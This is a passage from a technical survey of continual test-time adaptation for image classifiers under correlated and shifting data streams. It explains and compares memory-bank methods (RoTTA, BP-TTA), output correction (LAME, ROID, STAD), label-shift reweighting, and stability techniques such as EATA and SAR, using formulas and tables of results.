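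5. The teacher moves 0.1% of the way towards the student.

If the memory contains $M$ images, the loss is

$$L=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-A_i/N}}{1+e^{-A_i/N}}\;\ell_i,\qquad \ell_i=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p^{T}_k(x_i')\log p^{S}_k(x_i'').$$

$p^T$ and $p^S$ are the predictions of the teacher and the student. The teacher receives a resized and cropped version $x_i'$ of the image, and the student receives a heavily altered version $x_i''$, for example with different colours or a changed shape. The student is trained to match the teacher's prediction despite these changes. Each update moves the teacher only 0.1% of the way towards the student, so the teacher needs about 690 updates to cover half of a lasting change in the student, and a few bad updates hardly affect the targets.

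The fraction in front of $\ell_i$ reduces the influence of old images. It is 0.50 for a new image, 0.27 after 64 images and 0.007 after 320 images, or less than 11 seconds of video at 30 frames a second. This partly undoes the balance between classes. If the camera has recorded only cars for 11 seconds, each stored pedestrian has about 1/75 the weight of a new car, and the gradient comes almost entirely from cars. The normalisation statistics don't depend on age, so old pedestrians affect them as much as new cars do.

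### RoTTA's results in 2023

In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tested RoTTA on the 15 corruptions in sequence, at severity 5 and with a Dirichlet concentration of 0.1. The batch and the memory each held 64 images. The table gives average errors.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.4% |
| Batch statistics | 75.2% | 52.9% |
| Tent | 86.0% | 92.8% |
| CoTTA | 83.2% | 52.2% |
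| LAME, which corrects only the outputs | 39.5% | 40.5% |
| NOTE | 31.1% | 73.8% |
| RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |

NOTE's performance on CIFAR-100-C collapsed over the sequence of corruptions, which its average error doesn't show. Its error was 45.7% on the first corruption, close to the result in its own paper, but reached 91.8% on the tenth and 98.2% on the last. RoTTA remained stable, though it did slightly worse than the source model on three of the 15 corruptions. About 60% of RoTTA's total improvement came from Gaussian noise, shot noise and pixelation, where the source model's error was 68% to 75%.

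On DomainNet, RoTTA's average error was 2.2 points below that of LAME, the next best method. NOTE, Tent and CoTTA did worse than no adaptation.

The group then replaced one part of RoTTA at a time with a common alternative.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Complete RoTTA | 25.2% | 35.0% |
| Batch statistics instead of stored statistics | 75.4% | 51.3% |
| Incoming batches instead of the memory | 47.1% | 46.3% |
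| Entropy minimisation instead of teacher-student training | 78.2% | 95.0% |

Without the memory, RoTTA was worse than the source model on CIFAR-10-C and about equal to it on CIFAR-100-C. Even with the memory, RoTTA collapsed when the network learned by minimising entropy. This may explain why NOTE failed on CIFAR-100-C, since it also minimises entropy on a balanced memory, although the two systems normalise and select images differently.

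The order of the corruptions mattered as little on CIFAR-100-C as on CIFAR-10-C. Over the same ten orders, RoTTA averaged 35.9% error on CIFAR-100-C and NOTE averaged 76.1%. On CIFAR-10-C, NOTE averaged 30.5%. RoTTA's lead there was narrower in some orders, such as the one that began with shot noise, where RoTTA had 27.7% error and NOTE had 29.9%.

The group also varied the concentration on CIFAR-100-C. As it fell and the classes became more correlated, batch statistics, Tent and CoTTA deteriorated while RoTTA stayed fairly stable. (One sentence in the paper says that these methods get worse as the concentration rises, which contradicts the paper's own definition.)

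The scoring formula needs both of its terms. Error on CIFAR-100-C was 38.9% with the age term alone and 57.5% with the entropy term alone. The entropy term did poorly by itself because confident images got stuck in the memory. RoTTA's default settings gave the lowest error in every test of the weights on these terms, the averaging rate for the statistics, and the teacher's update speed. Those tests used CIFAR-100-C, as did one of the headline results, so that result may be slightly optimistic.

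### How a memory fails

A memory can look balanced while containing only one class. In the one-channel example, bad weather moves class A to a mean of 4 and class B to a mean of 2. Suppose the system starts in this weather with an empty memory, and only A images arrive. At first the network labels them all A, and the stored statistics drift towards 4. Once they reach 3.5, the network mislabels 16% of the A images as B, and these fill the places reserved for B.

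Inputs that belong to none of the classes cause a related problem, because the network still assigns each of them to some class. A plastic bag on the road can take one of the places in memory meant for pedestrians. RoTTA's entropy term tends to remove such an image if the prediction is uncertain, but a network can also be confidently wrong. In 2023, some members of the NOTE group proposed SoTTA, which filters out these irrelevant inputs.

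Even with correct labels, the images in memory may not be varied. RoTTA tends to keep recent images with confident predictions, so its seven places for cars can easily fill with seven frames of one car. This may be why RoTTA lost most of its advantage when Alhuwaider and colleagues repeated images to imitate video.

RoTTA's memory also cannot represent every class when there are more classes than places. With 64 places, it can store images from at most 64 of 100 classes, or 6.4% of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet. A larger memory would cover more classes, but each gradient step would take longer if it used every stored image.

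Stored samples take up little space on most computers. At one byte per colour value, 64 images of 224 by 224 pixels take about 9.6 MB, and 1,000 take about 150 MB. NOTE's algorithm stores the images as well as their predicted labels and needs the images for later updates, although Gong and colleagues call its extra memory use negligible because it "merely stores predicted labels".

The privacy risk is harder to judge, and none of the papers on these methods measures it. A surveillance camera with a memory bank keeps pictures of passers-by that it would otherwise discard after each batch. A picture from a rare class may stay for hours, until a similar one replaces it.

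Li and colleagues revised RoTTA later in 2023 under the name GRoTTA. They removed age and entropy from the selection rule and kept only the balance between classes. They also added a loss term that preserves knowledge from the source model, and a final step that adjusts predictions to the current mix of classes. They report improvements over competing methods of 14.6 points on CIFAR-10-C, 17.5 on CIFAR-100-C, 10.5 on ImageNet-C and 9.9 on DomainNet, and of 6.1 on PACS and 4.5 on OfficeHome, two smaller collections of images in several styles. These improvements include the effect of adjusting the predictions, so they don't show whether the simpler memory is better. RoTTA's tests don't show this either, because none of them removed age and entropy together.

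### Filling the memory before the stream begins

Alhuwaider and colleagues suspected that RoTTA does poorly on strongly correlated video partly because its memory starts empty. If the camera records only cars at first, the memory contains no examples of the other classes. Their method, AdvMem, therefore fills the memory with synthetic images before the stream starts.

AdvMem starts each synthetic image as random noise and assigns it a random class. It then changes the pixels by gradient descent, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network predicts the assigned class. The images don't have to be recognizable to a person. This requires no training data, and the memory's usual replacement rule later removes the synthetic images.

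The group tested AdvMem on ITD, its benchmark of object videos, and added RoTTA's memory to Tent and SHOT-IM. The table shows average errors with an empty memory and with AdvMem.

| | Random order, empty | Random order, AdvMem | Grouped by class, empty | Grouped by class, AdvMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent with memory | 93.8% | 78.9% | 93.8% | 88.0% |
| SHOT-IM with memory | 93.4% | 48.9% | 93.6% | 91.7% |
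| RoTTA | 51.3% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 75.5% |

Tent and SHOT-IM had errors of 94% to 95% without a memory, and adding an empty one hardly helped. AdvMem helped RoTTA only when the videos were grouped by class, and RoTTA still did worse than the source model, which had an error of 62.4% on shuffled ITD frames.

These results only partly fit the explanation. If missing classes were the problem, AdvMem should help most when the videos are grouped by class, because some classes then appear very late. That was true for RoTTA, but SHOT-IM gained 44.5 points when the videos came in random order and only 1.9 when they were grouped by class. Starting instead with clean training images, which represent the missing classes at least as well, brought no improvement. The synthetic images may therefore help for some other reason, perhaps by changing the early gradients or normalisation statistics.

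### BP-TTA and later tests of RoTTA

*BP-TTA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds each training batch from the current images first, which reduces the delay that RoTTA's memory adds after the weather changes. For each predicted class, it keeps the current images with the highest prediction confidence, up to a fixed number. If a class has too few, it adds the highest-confidence stored images, and if there are still too few, it repeats the highest-confidence image.

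The age term $e^{A/N}$ in BP-TTA's replacement score, $e^{A/N}+H$, grows without limit, which prevents images from staying in memory indefinitely. On CIFAR-10-C, where the memory has 100 places, any new image of the same class can replace a confident old one after about 120 batches. A confident image can therefore stay for most of a domain, which lasts 157 batches.

The method also keeps a prototype $p_k$ for each class, a vector that represents the typical features of that class just before the final classifier. Each prototype starts as the classifier's own weights for the class. When the teacher assigns an image with features $z$ to class $k$ with enough confidence, at least 80% on the CIFAR datasets, BP-TTA updates

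$$p_k\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,p_k+\alpha z.$$

The loss is a teacher-student term plus ten times the average of $1-\cos(z,p_k)$ over the images with confident predictions. The second term pulls each such image's features $z$ towards the prototype $p_k$ of its predicted class. On CIFAR-10-C the averaging rate $\alpha$ is 0.7, so only about 3% of the starting prototype remains after three updates, and the prototype mostly reflects the last few images.

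The table gives the errors that Huang and colleagues measured on streams with 15 successive corruptions and correlated classes.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5% | 46.5% | 81.9% |
| RoTTA | 24.9% | 38.5% | 68.6% |
| BP-TTA without prototypes | 25.6% | 37.8% | 67.8% |
| BP-TTA | 21.8% | 36.6% | 66.8% |
| RoTTA, average over ten orders | 26.1% | 39.3% | 69.6% |
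| BP-TTA, average over ten orders | 24.3% | 37.3% | 67.7% |

The new way of building batches made little difference on its own, and was slightly worse than RoTTA on CIFAR-10-C. The prototypes added most of the improvement on CIFAR-10-C, but they depended on balanced batches. Without balancing, the prototypes gave error rates of 50.9% on CIFAR-10-C and 66.0% on CIFAR-100-C, worse than no adaptation.

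Several details weaken the comparison. BP-TTA's lead on CIFAR-10-C shrinks from 3.1 to 1.8 points when averaged over ten orders of corruptions. Its memory also holds 100, 200 and 1,000 images on the three datasets, while RoTTA's holds 64, because the group ran each competing method with the settings from its original paper. The main CIFAR-100-C test used a concentration of 0.01. At 0.1, the value in RoTTA's original test, BP-TTA had 35.2% error, about the same as the 35.0% that Yuan and colleagues reported for RoTTA in 2023 with the same network design but a different order of corruptions.

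BP-TTA has a clearer advantage over RoTTA when conditions change quickly. Huang and colleagues split each ImageNet-C corruption into eight parts, so that the stream switched between corruptions eight times as often. RoTTA's error rose from 68.6% to 78.6%, and BP-TTA's rose from 66.8% to 74.9%. The gap roughly doubled, as one would expect if RoTTA's memory updates too slowly.

RoTTA's benefit varies widely between tests. Wang, Chi and colleagues found that it did worse than the source model on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, whereas here it did much better. The two streams differ in how they group the classes, among other things. On CIFAR-10-C, Huang and colleagues also tried two networks that already resisted corruption well, which had 18.0% and 18.3% error without adaptation. RoTTA raised the error slightly, to 18.1% and 19.4%, while BP-TTA lowered it to 15.8% and 15.9%.

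## Correcting predictions without updating the network

Temporal correlation, which a memory bank is meant to remove as a bias, also carries information. If nearly every frame in the last two seconds showed a car, an ambiguous frame probably shows one too. Several methods use this information to correct the network's predictions while leaving all or nearly all of its weights unchanged.

### Agreement between similar images

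Boudiaf and colleagues designed LAME (Laplacian Adjusted Maximum-likelihood Estimation) to correct one batch at a time. For each image $i$, the source model supplies class probabilities $q_i$ and a feature vector from just before the final classifier. LAME looks for corrected probabilities $z_i$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i\cdot z_j .$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the first sum grows as the corrected probabilities move away from the original ones. The affinity $w_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of image $j$ in feature space, and 0 otherwise. The second sum therefore rewards neighbours for having the same class. To find a solution, LAME starts from $z_i=q_i$ and repeats

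$$z_{ik}\leftarrow\frac{q_{ik}\,\exp\!\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk}\big)}{\sum_{k'}q_{ik'}\,\exp\!\big(\sum_j w_{ij}z_{jk'}\big)}$$

until the values settle. (With symmetric affinities, exact differentiation would double the exponent, so the published update in effect halves the weight of the second sum.)

In an example with two classes, car and pedestrian, three images are all neighbours of each other, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 for car. In the first round, LAME multiplies the third image's 0.4 for car by $e^{0.9+0.8}=5.47$ and its 0.6 for pedestrian by $e^{0.1+0.2}=1.35$. After normalisation, its probability of being a car is 0.73.

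| Probability of car | Source model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Image 2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Image 3 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

LAME makes the same update whether the third image shows a car or a pedestrian, correcting a mistake in the first case and creating one in the second. The update's value therefore depends on how often similar images in a batch share a class.

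LAME raised average accuracy on the seven test streams where Tent had averaged worse than no adaptation. With the same setting throughout, accuracy rose from 52.1% to 55.7% for the ResNet-50 used for tuning, and from 67.7% to 71.2% for a vision transformer. Nearly all of the gain came from streams with unusual class frequencies or correlated classes. The gain averaged 6.7 points on the three correlated streams, two of which were made from video. On shuffled, balanced streams, LAME didn't help, and at worst it lowered accuracy by about half a point. It needed roughly half the time and memory of Tent because it computes no gradients.

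### When the neighbours are wrong

On the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream that Yuan and colleagues built to test RoTTA, LAME reduced average error from the source model's 43.5% to 39.5%, but it helped mainly on corruptions where the source model was already fairly accurate. Error fell from 9.3% to 5.4% for brightness and from 26.6% to 18.6% for elastic distortion, but only from 58.5% to 57.0% for pixelation, and it rose from 72.3% to 73.2% for Gaussian noise. When most predictions are wrong, adjusting an image's prediction towards those of its neighbours mainly spreads mistakes.

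LAME can still help when the source model is weak. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023) ran it on an ImageNet-C stream with correlated classes and mixed corruptions, where it cut one transformer's error from 64.0% to 37.4%. LAME's success may depend on whether the wrong predictions agree with each other. With 1,000 classes, mistakes on similar images can scatter over many classes while the correct predictions reinforce each other. Severe noise may instead push a ten-class network repeatedly towards the same wrong answer. This is a conjecture, but it would account for both results.

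Published results for LAME on balanced streams contradict each other. Marsden and colleagues measured 64.3% error for LAME on CIFAR-10-C with shuffled classes, compared with 43.5% for the source model. On CIFAR-100-C, LAME had 98.5% error and the source model 46.4%. They attribute the higher error to LAME's tendency to predict only a few classes in each batch. But in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024) found that LAME changed the error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 by only 0.01 points. Their source model also had 43.5% error, so the two groups probably used the same network.

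The batch size and the affinities could explain the difference, but the order of the corruptions can't, because LAME carries nothing from one batch to the next. If $n$ neighbours all assign a class with certainty, LAME multiplies the odds of that class by $e^n$, which is 2.7 for one neighbour and 148 for five. A setting that suits a run of car images can therefore make correct predictions wrong in a mixed batch. Using LAME on a stream that is only sometimes correlated would require checking for this on labelled data first.

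### Reweighting for new class frequencies

LAME responds to the mix of classes only indirectly, through agreement between neighbours. Other methods estimate the class frequencies and correct for them explicitly. Most of this work comes from a separate literature on label shift, a topic that Maharana and colleagues leave out of their survey of continual adaptation.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, assume pure label shift, so $p(x\mid y)$ stays as it was in training. Write $p_0$ for the training distribution and $p_t$ for the distribution at time $t$. Bayes' rule gives

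$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{p_t(y)\,p(x\mid y)}{p_t(x)},\qquad p(x\mid y)=\frac{p_0(y\mid x)\,p_0(x)}{p_0(y)} .$$

Substituting the second expression into the first gives

$$p_t(y\mid x)=\frac{p_0(x)}{p_t(x)}\cdot\frac{p_t(y)}{p_0(y)}\;p_0(y\mid x).$$

The first fraction is the same for every class, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The correction therefore multiplies each predicted probability by the class's new frequency divided by its old frequency.

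Wu and colleagues use the example of a model that distinguishes flu from hay fever, which have similar symptoms but different seasons. Suppose the training data contained equal numbers of both and the model gives a patient a 40% probability of flu. In a winter week when 80% of cases are flu, the weights are $0.8/0.5=1.6$ for flu and $0.2/0.5=0.4$ for hay fever. Multiplying the model's probabilities by these weights gives 0.64 and 0.24, so the corrected probability of flu is $0.64/(0.64+0.24)$, or 73%. The calculation relies on realistic probabilities from the model. If a network is 99% confident in predictions that are right 80% of the time, the new frequencies will barely change them, so Wu and colleagues calibrate the network first.

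### Estimating the frequencies without labels

The new frequencies are unknown, and counting predictions gives a biased estimate because the model makes mistakes. A confusion matrix $C$ describes those mistakes. Its entry $C_{ij}$ is the probability that the model predicts class $j$ when the true class is $i$, and developers can measure it on labelled data before deployment. If $q$ is the vector of true class frequencies and $r$ the vector of predicted ones, then

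$$r=C^{\top}q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=(C^{\top})^{-1}r .$$

Suppose the model recognises 90% of flu cases and 80% of hay fever cases, mistaking the other 20% of hay fever cases for flu. If it predicts flu for 83% of patients in one week, the true share of flu cases $q$ satisfies $0.9q+0.2(1-q)=0.83$, which gives 90%.

The same formula works on a single patient. A prediction of flu becomes an estimate of 1.14 for flu and −0.14 for hay fever, and a prediction of hay fever becomes −0.29 and 1.29. These values are impossible as frequencies, but they are right on average, so their average over many patients approaches the true shares. With a true share of 90%, an average over 100 patients has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With a weaker source model that recognised only 60% of each disease, the standard error would be about 25 points, and the same precision would require about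 20 times as many patients.

The estimates also allow an algorithm to update its weights by gradient descent, since they give an unbiased estimate of the classification error for any choice of weights. Wu and colleagues measure success by regret, meaning how much higher the algorithm's average error is than that of the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. For gradient descent over $T$ samples, they prove that

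$$\text{expected regret}\le L\sqrt{2/T},$$

where $L$ limits the size of the gradients. A stream 100 times as long therefore reduces the bound to a tenth. The proof assumes that the error is a convex function of the weights, which holds only approximately in their experiments. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) also uses an inverted confusion matrix, but it criticises this assumption.

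Fixed weights are a weak baseline for a stream that keeps changing. In a test on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues switched the stream back and forth between 55% dogs and 55% cats. They compared gradient descent with averaging the frequency estimates over either all past samples or a recent window. The table gives the error for three intervals between switches.

| | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
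|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.63% | 11.62% | 11.63% |
| Best fixed weights | 10.25% | 10.24% | 10.24% |
| Average of all past estimates | 10.27% | 10.25% | 10.33% |
| Average of the last 100 | 12.15% | 8.85% | 8.46% |
| Average of the last 1,000 | 10.25% | 11.16% | 7.84% |
| Gradient descent | 10.24% | 10.21% | 10.05% |

Gradient descent matches the best fixed weights, as the theorem guarantees, but does little better. A short window can do much better, but it does badly when its length equals the time between switches, because most of its samples come from the previous phase during the first half of each phase. On 58,437 computer science preprints in order of submission, the 100-sample window raised the error from 27.2% to 30.1%, while gradient descent lowered it to 25.5%.

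Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Online Label Shift*, address this weakness by using online regression to track the class frequencies. Their guarantee is for dynamic regret, which measures performance against a standard that can also change over time, and it doesn't require knowing in advance how much the frequencies will drift. They report that accuracy often improved by 1% to 3%.

All these guarantees fail if the classes start to look different. Suppose a new strain of flu has milder symptoms and the model recognises only 60% of cases. If half of the patients have it, the model predicts flu for $0.5\times0.6+0.5\times0.2=40\%$ of them. The old confusion matrix turns this into an estimate of 29%, and the correction then makes the model even less likely to diagnose flu. A car camera has the same problem if rain hides pedestrians more than cars.

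### Prior correction in ROID

ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, is designed for streams where both the images and the class frequencies change. Unlike LAME, it updates the network, training the normalisation parameters and averaging them with those of the source model. It gives less weight to images whose predictions resemble the recent average prediction, which discourages the network from favouring any class. However, a network that treats all classes as equally common is at a disadvantage when the stream contains many cars in a row. ROID therefore reweights the final predictions in a step separate from training.

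It has no confusion matrix, since an old one would no longer fit. Instead, it averages the predicted probabilities over the batch to get a rough frequency $\hat p_k$ for each of the $K$ classes, and smooths it:

$$\bar p_k=\frac{\hat p_k+\gamma}{1+\gamma K},\qquad \gamma=\frac{\max(1/B,\,1/K)}{\max_k\hat p_k},$$

where $B$ is the batch size. ROID then multiplies each prediction by $\bar p_k$. It doesn't need to divide by an old frequency, because it assumes that the adapted network treats all classes equally.

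With ten classes and a batch of 64, an even batch gives $\gamma=1$ and leaves the predictions unchanged. If the average prediction over the batch is 90% car, with the rest split equally among the other nine classes, $\gamma$ is 0.11. The smoothed frequencies are then 48% for car and 5.8% for each other class, a ratio of about 8, compared with 81 without smoothing. An image predicted as 30% car and 70% pedestrian becomes 78% car after the correction. If the network misclassifies most of the batch as pedestrians, the same rule reinforces that mistake, but the wrong estimate affects only that batch.

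Prior correction accounts for most of ROID's advantage on correlated streams. With images sorted by class, the average error over several configurations was 54.6% for the source model, 45.7% for ROID without the correction, and 26.8% for complete ROID. When the stream also mixed domains, the correction lowered the error from 43.8% to 23.5%. On streams with shuffled classes, it changed the error by at most 0.1 points, so the smoothing works as intended. Sorted streams favor the correction, however, because the dominant class is almost always the correct label. The benefit should be smaller on real streams with shorter runs of each class and more varied scenes.

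### Tracking class prototypes through time

Prior correction changes how readily the network predicts a class, but not its representation of the class. State-space Test-time Adaptation (STAD), by Schirmer and colleagues, tracks how that representation changes. It keeps the feature extractor frozen and replaces only the weights of the last layer, which serve as class prototypes like those in BP-TTA. STAD assumes that the prototypes drift gradually and estimates their current positions.

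A state-space model describes a hidden quantity that changes over time and the observations it produces. Here the prototypes are hidden and the image features are the observations. STAD processes each batch in two steps:

1. In the prediction step, it carries each prototype forward from the previous batch and increases its uncertainty, because the class may have drifted.
2. In the correction step, it estimates the probability that each image belongs to each class, and moves the prototypes towards the images assigned to them.

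The updated prototypes then classify the same batch. In the Gaussian version, each class has a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements. For a single feature, let the prototype have mean $m$ and uncertainty (variance) $P$, and let the class assignments be known. If drift adds a variance $Q$ per step and single images vary around the prototype with variance $R$, then $n$ images with mean $\bar h$ give

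$$m\leftarrow m+g\,(\bar h-m),\qquad g=\frac{P+Q}{P+Q+R/n}.$$

With $m=1$, $P=0.03$, $Q=0.01$ and $R=0.25$, 25 images with a mean of 1.5 give a gain $g$ of 0.8 and move the prototype to 1.4. A single image at 1.5 gives a gain of 0.14 and moves it only to 1.07. If a class doesn't appear, its prototype stays the same but becomes more uncertain, so the next images of that class move it further. A running average with a fixed rate doesn't adjust for the number of images or for how long a class has been absent.

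The Gaussian version needs a lot of memory and computation when there are many features, because it stores and inverts large covariance matrices. A second version scales every feature vector to length 1 and models only its direction, using the von Mises-Fisher distribution, which is roughly a Gaussian on a sphere.

STAD depends on gradual drift. In the one-channel example, both prototypes can follow if the weather adds 3 in small steps. If it adds 3 at once, the B images have a mean of 2, which is closer to A's old prototype at +1 than to B's at −1, so STAD would assign nearly everything to A. STAD also models each class's drift independently, so it doesn't use the shift that rain causes in one class's images to adjust another class's prototype.

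Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on three datasets with real changes over time. Yearbook contains American high-school portraits, which the network classifies by gender, with training images from 1930–1969 and test images from 1970–2013. EVIS contains search images of products and vehicles in ten categories, with training images from 2009–2011 and test images from 2012–2020. FMoW-Time contains satellite images of 62 types of land use, with training images from 2002–2012 and test images from 2013–2017. The first error in each cell is for shuffled classes and the second is for images sorted by class.

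| | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.7% / 18.7% | 43.4% / 43.4% | 31.1% / 31.1% |
| Batch statistics | 15.5% / 29.5% | 54.3% / 85.5% | 32.4% / 89.9% |
| LAME | 18.4% / 17.3% | 43.3% / 30.6% | 31.7% / 17.0% |
| STAD, von Mises-Fisher | 14.5% / 15.5% | 43.3% / 37.9% | 31.1% / 13.8% |
| STAD, Gaussian | 13.8% / 15.3% | not reported | not reported |

The researchers created the order of the classes, although the images come from real years. When the classes were shuffled, STAD clearly improved accuracy only on Yearbook and made practically no difference on EVIS and FMoW-Time. Its large gains on those two datasets came when the images were sorted by class, and LAME, which tracks nothing through time, also gained a great deal there. The evidence that STAD follows real drift therefore comes mainly from Yearbook, where the source model's accuracy varied by about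 4 points between training runs.

When Schirmer and colleagues removed the prediction step and fitted new prototypes to each batch, Yearbook error rose from 14.5% to 39.0%, far above the source model's error. This shows that a single batch contains too little information to locate the classes. A simpler running average of prototypes would also carry information forward, and this result doesn't show that a state-space model is better. *A probabilistic framework for online test-time adaptation* (2026) argues more broadly for probabilistic methods, which can estimate their own uncertainty and average over several possible models.

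### Whether frozen weights make a method safe

Advocates of output correction often present frozen weights as a safeguard. This is fully true for LAME, since a bad batch cannot affect the next one, but Boudiaf and colleagues acknowledge that LAME can't accumulate knowledge either. Other methods keep the weights of the feature extractor fixed but retain information from earlier test data. Frequency estimates can stay wrong for as long as their window lasts, and a prototype that has drifted onto the wrong class will attract more images of that class. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) computes its correction in closed form from a bank of confident test samples, but confident mistakes can enter the bank, as they can the caches used with vision-language models. Deleting this stored information restores the source model exactly, so such failures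 are easy to undo once someone notices them.

Frozen features also limit what a correction can achieve. In the one-channel example, moving the boundary to 3 fully corrects for the weather because A and B are still as far apart as before. But if a layer caps every value at 1.5, practically all A images and 84% of B images reach the cap after the weather adds 3, and later layers receive the same value for all of them. On a shuffled, balanced stream, no change to the classifier can then bring the error below 42%, but changing the normalisation before the cap could.

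Schirmer and colleagues tested STAD on shuffled CIFAR-10-C images, raising the corruption severity from 1 to 5, and averaged the error over all levels. STAD lowered the error from 26.5% to 23.0%, but batch statistics alone lowered it to 14.6%, and CoTTA, which updates the whole network, lowered it to 11.8%. STAD did better than both on Yearbook and EVIS, where fashions and products changed but the images were not artificially corrupted.

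Marsden and colleagues' comparison of LAME with ROID suggests the same conclusion. Both methods exploit correlated classes, but only ROID adapts the features. The table gives errors on streams that mix domains. ImageNet-D109 is a subset of DomainNet with 109 classes. Both networks are transformers.

| | ImageNet-C, Swin | ImageNet-C, ViT | ImageNet-D109, Swin | ImageNet-D109, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
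| Source model | 64.0% | 60.2% | 51.4% | 53.6% |
| LAME | 37.4% | 36.1% | 28.0% | 29.2% |
| ROID | 28.6% | 23.6% | 28.3% | 29.4% |

ROID's error was 9 to 12 points lower than LAME's on corrupted photographs. On paintings, sketches and other styles, updating the network was no better than correcting its outputs.

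## Keeping the model stable over long streams

ROID outperformed output correction on corrupted photographs because it updates the network, but an update can also damage the network and affect its predictions on later batches. A short test may end before this damage is noticeable.

### Error accumulation, forgetting and collapse

According to Maharana and colleagues, the two main risks of continual adaptation are error accumulation and forgetting what the source model could do. Either can lead to collapse, but error accumulation, forgetting and collapse look different on an error curve.

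When errors accumulate, the error rate rises slowly even though conditions are no harder. Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the rise is easiest to see when the same conditions return. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, ran through CIFAR-10-C's 15 corruptions 20 times, with correlated classes. RoTTA's average error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 54.1% on the tenth and 70.3% on the last. It first exceeded the source model's 43.5% on the seventh pass, so a single-pass test would have missed the problem.

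A curve of error over time may not show forgetting until conditions return to normal, when the error jumps. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) measured forgetting more directly with the negative flip rate, the share of images that the source model classifies correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. Over 20 passes through ImageNet-C, CoTTA had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, 52.8%, but its negative flip rate kept rising from pass to pass.

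When a model collapses, its error rises steeply to the level of random guessing and stays there whatever the conditions. Hoang and colleagues ran TRIBE through ImageNet-C repeatedly, and its error climbed slowly from 63.6% to 79.8% over ten passes. Three passes later it was 99.4%, and it never recovered.

*RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) uses "collapse" more broadly, to mean any drop in accuracy below the source model's. A model can collapse in this sense while still predicting every class.

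### Filtering samples and penalising changes

EATA limits the damage at each update. It skips images with uncertain predictions, skips images whose predictions resemble the average of earlier ones, and penalises changes to weights that were important in the source model. For an image with predicted probabilities $p$ and entropy $H$, the loss without the penalty is

$$L=\mathbb 1[H<H_0]\;\mathbb 1\big[|\cos(p,\bar p)|<c_0\big]\;e^{H_0-H}\,H,$$

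where $\bar p$ is the average of earlier predictions and $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the thresholds are $H_0=0.4\ln 1000\approx 2.76$ and $c_0=0.05$. An image with an entropy of 0.5 then gets a weight of 9.6, one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3, and one with an entropy of 3 has no effect.

The redundancy filter counteracts runs of one class. If the average prediction is spread evenly over $K$ classes, a fully confident prediction has a cosine of $1/\sqrt K$ with it. For 1,000 classes this is 0.032, which passes a threshold of 0.05. If one class grows to more than about 1.6 times its equal share of the average, confident predictions of that class no longer pass. The threshold has to suit the number of classes, because with ten classes the cosine is 0.32 even when the average is balanced, and a threshold of 0.05 would exclude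 every confident prediction.

The penalty has the form

$$\lambda\sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2 ,$$

where $\theta_{0,i}$ is the source value of weight $i$ and $\omega_i$ measures its importance. EATA estimates importance from Fisher information, which is large when small changes to a weight strongly affect the predictions, and needs a small set of unlabelled images from the training distribution to do so. If the entropy loss pushes a weight with constant force $g$, the weight stops at a distance of $g/(2\lambda\omega_i)$ from its source value. Without the penalty it would keep moving.

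Press and colleagues tested EATA with and without the penalty. (The version without it is called ETA.) On a short stream of 15 ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence, with 750,000 images, the penalty lowered accuracy slightly, from 43.8% to 41.8%. On a longer stream, the medium level of CCC with 7.5 million images, ETA fell to 1.1%, while EATA had 35.4% and the source model 17.3%. With a vision transformer, however, EATA had 38.5% accuracy on the same level of CCC, below the source model's 42.0%, and a stronger penalty did not stabilise it.

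SAR also filters by entropy, for a different reason. Niu and colleagues had found that samples with large gradients can set off a collapse, and they use high entropy as a sign of such samples. For the samples that remain, SAR minimises the highest entropy within a small distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb 1\big[H(x;\theta)<H_0\big]\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\rho}H(x;\theta+\Delta).$$

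SAR moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest and computes the gradient there. It then applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat minima, where a small change to the weights hardly affects the entropy, so a harmful sample that passes the filter does less damage. Each update requires two gradient calculations instead of one.

SAR also keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the source weights when this average becomes very small, because a collapsed network makes every prediction with high confidence. However, a run of easy images can also lower the average. SAR may also miss a collapse in which the network predicts only ten of 1,000 classes but still spreads probability among those ten.

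In 2025 Niu and colleagues extended SAR with two penalties on the network's features. The first reduces correlations between features, because they had observed that these stay stable or fall while adaptation works and rise sharply during a collapse. The second takes the average of the typical feature vectors of each class and discourages the network from favouring any class when it classifies that average.

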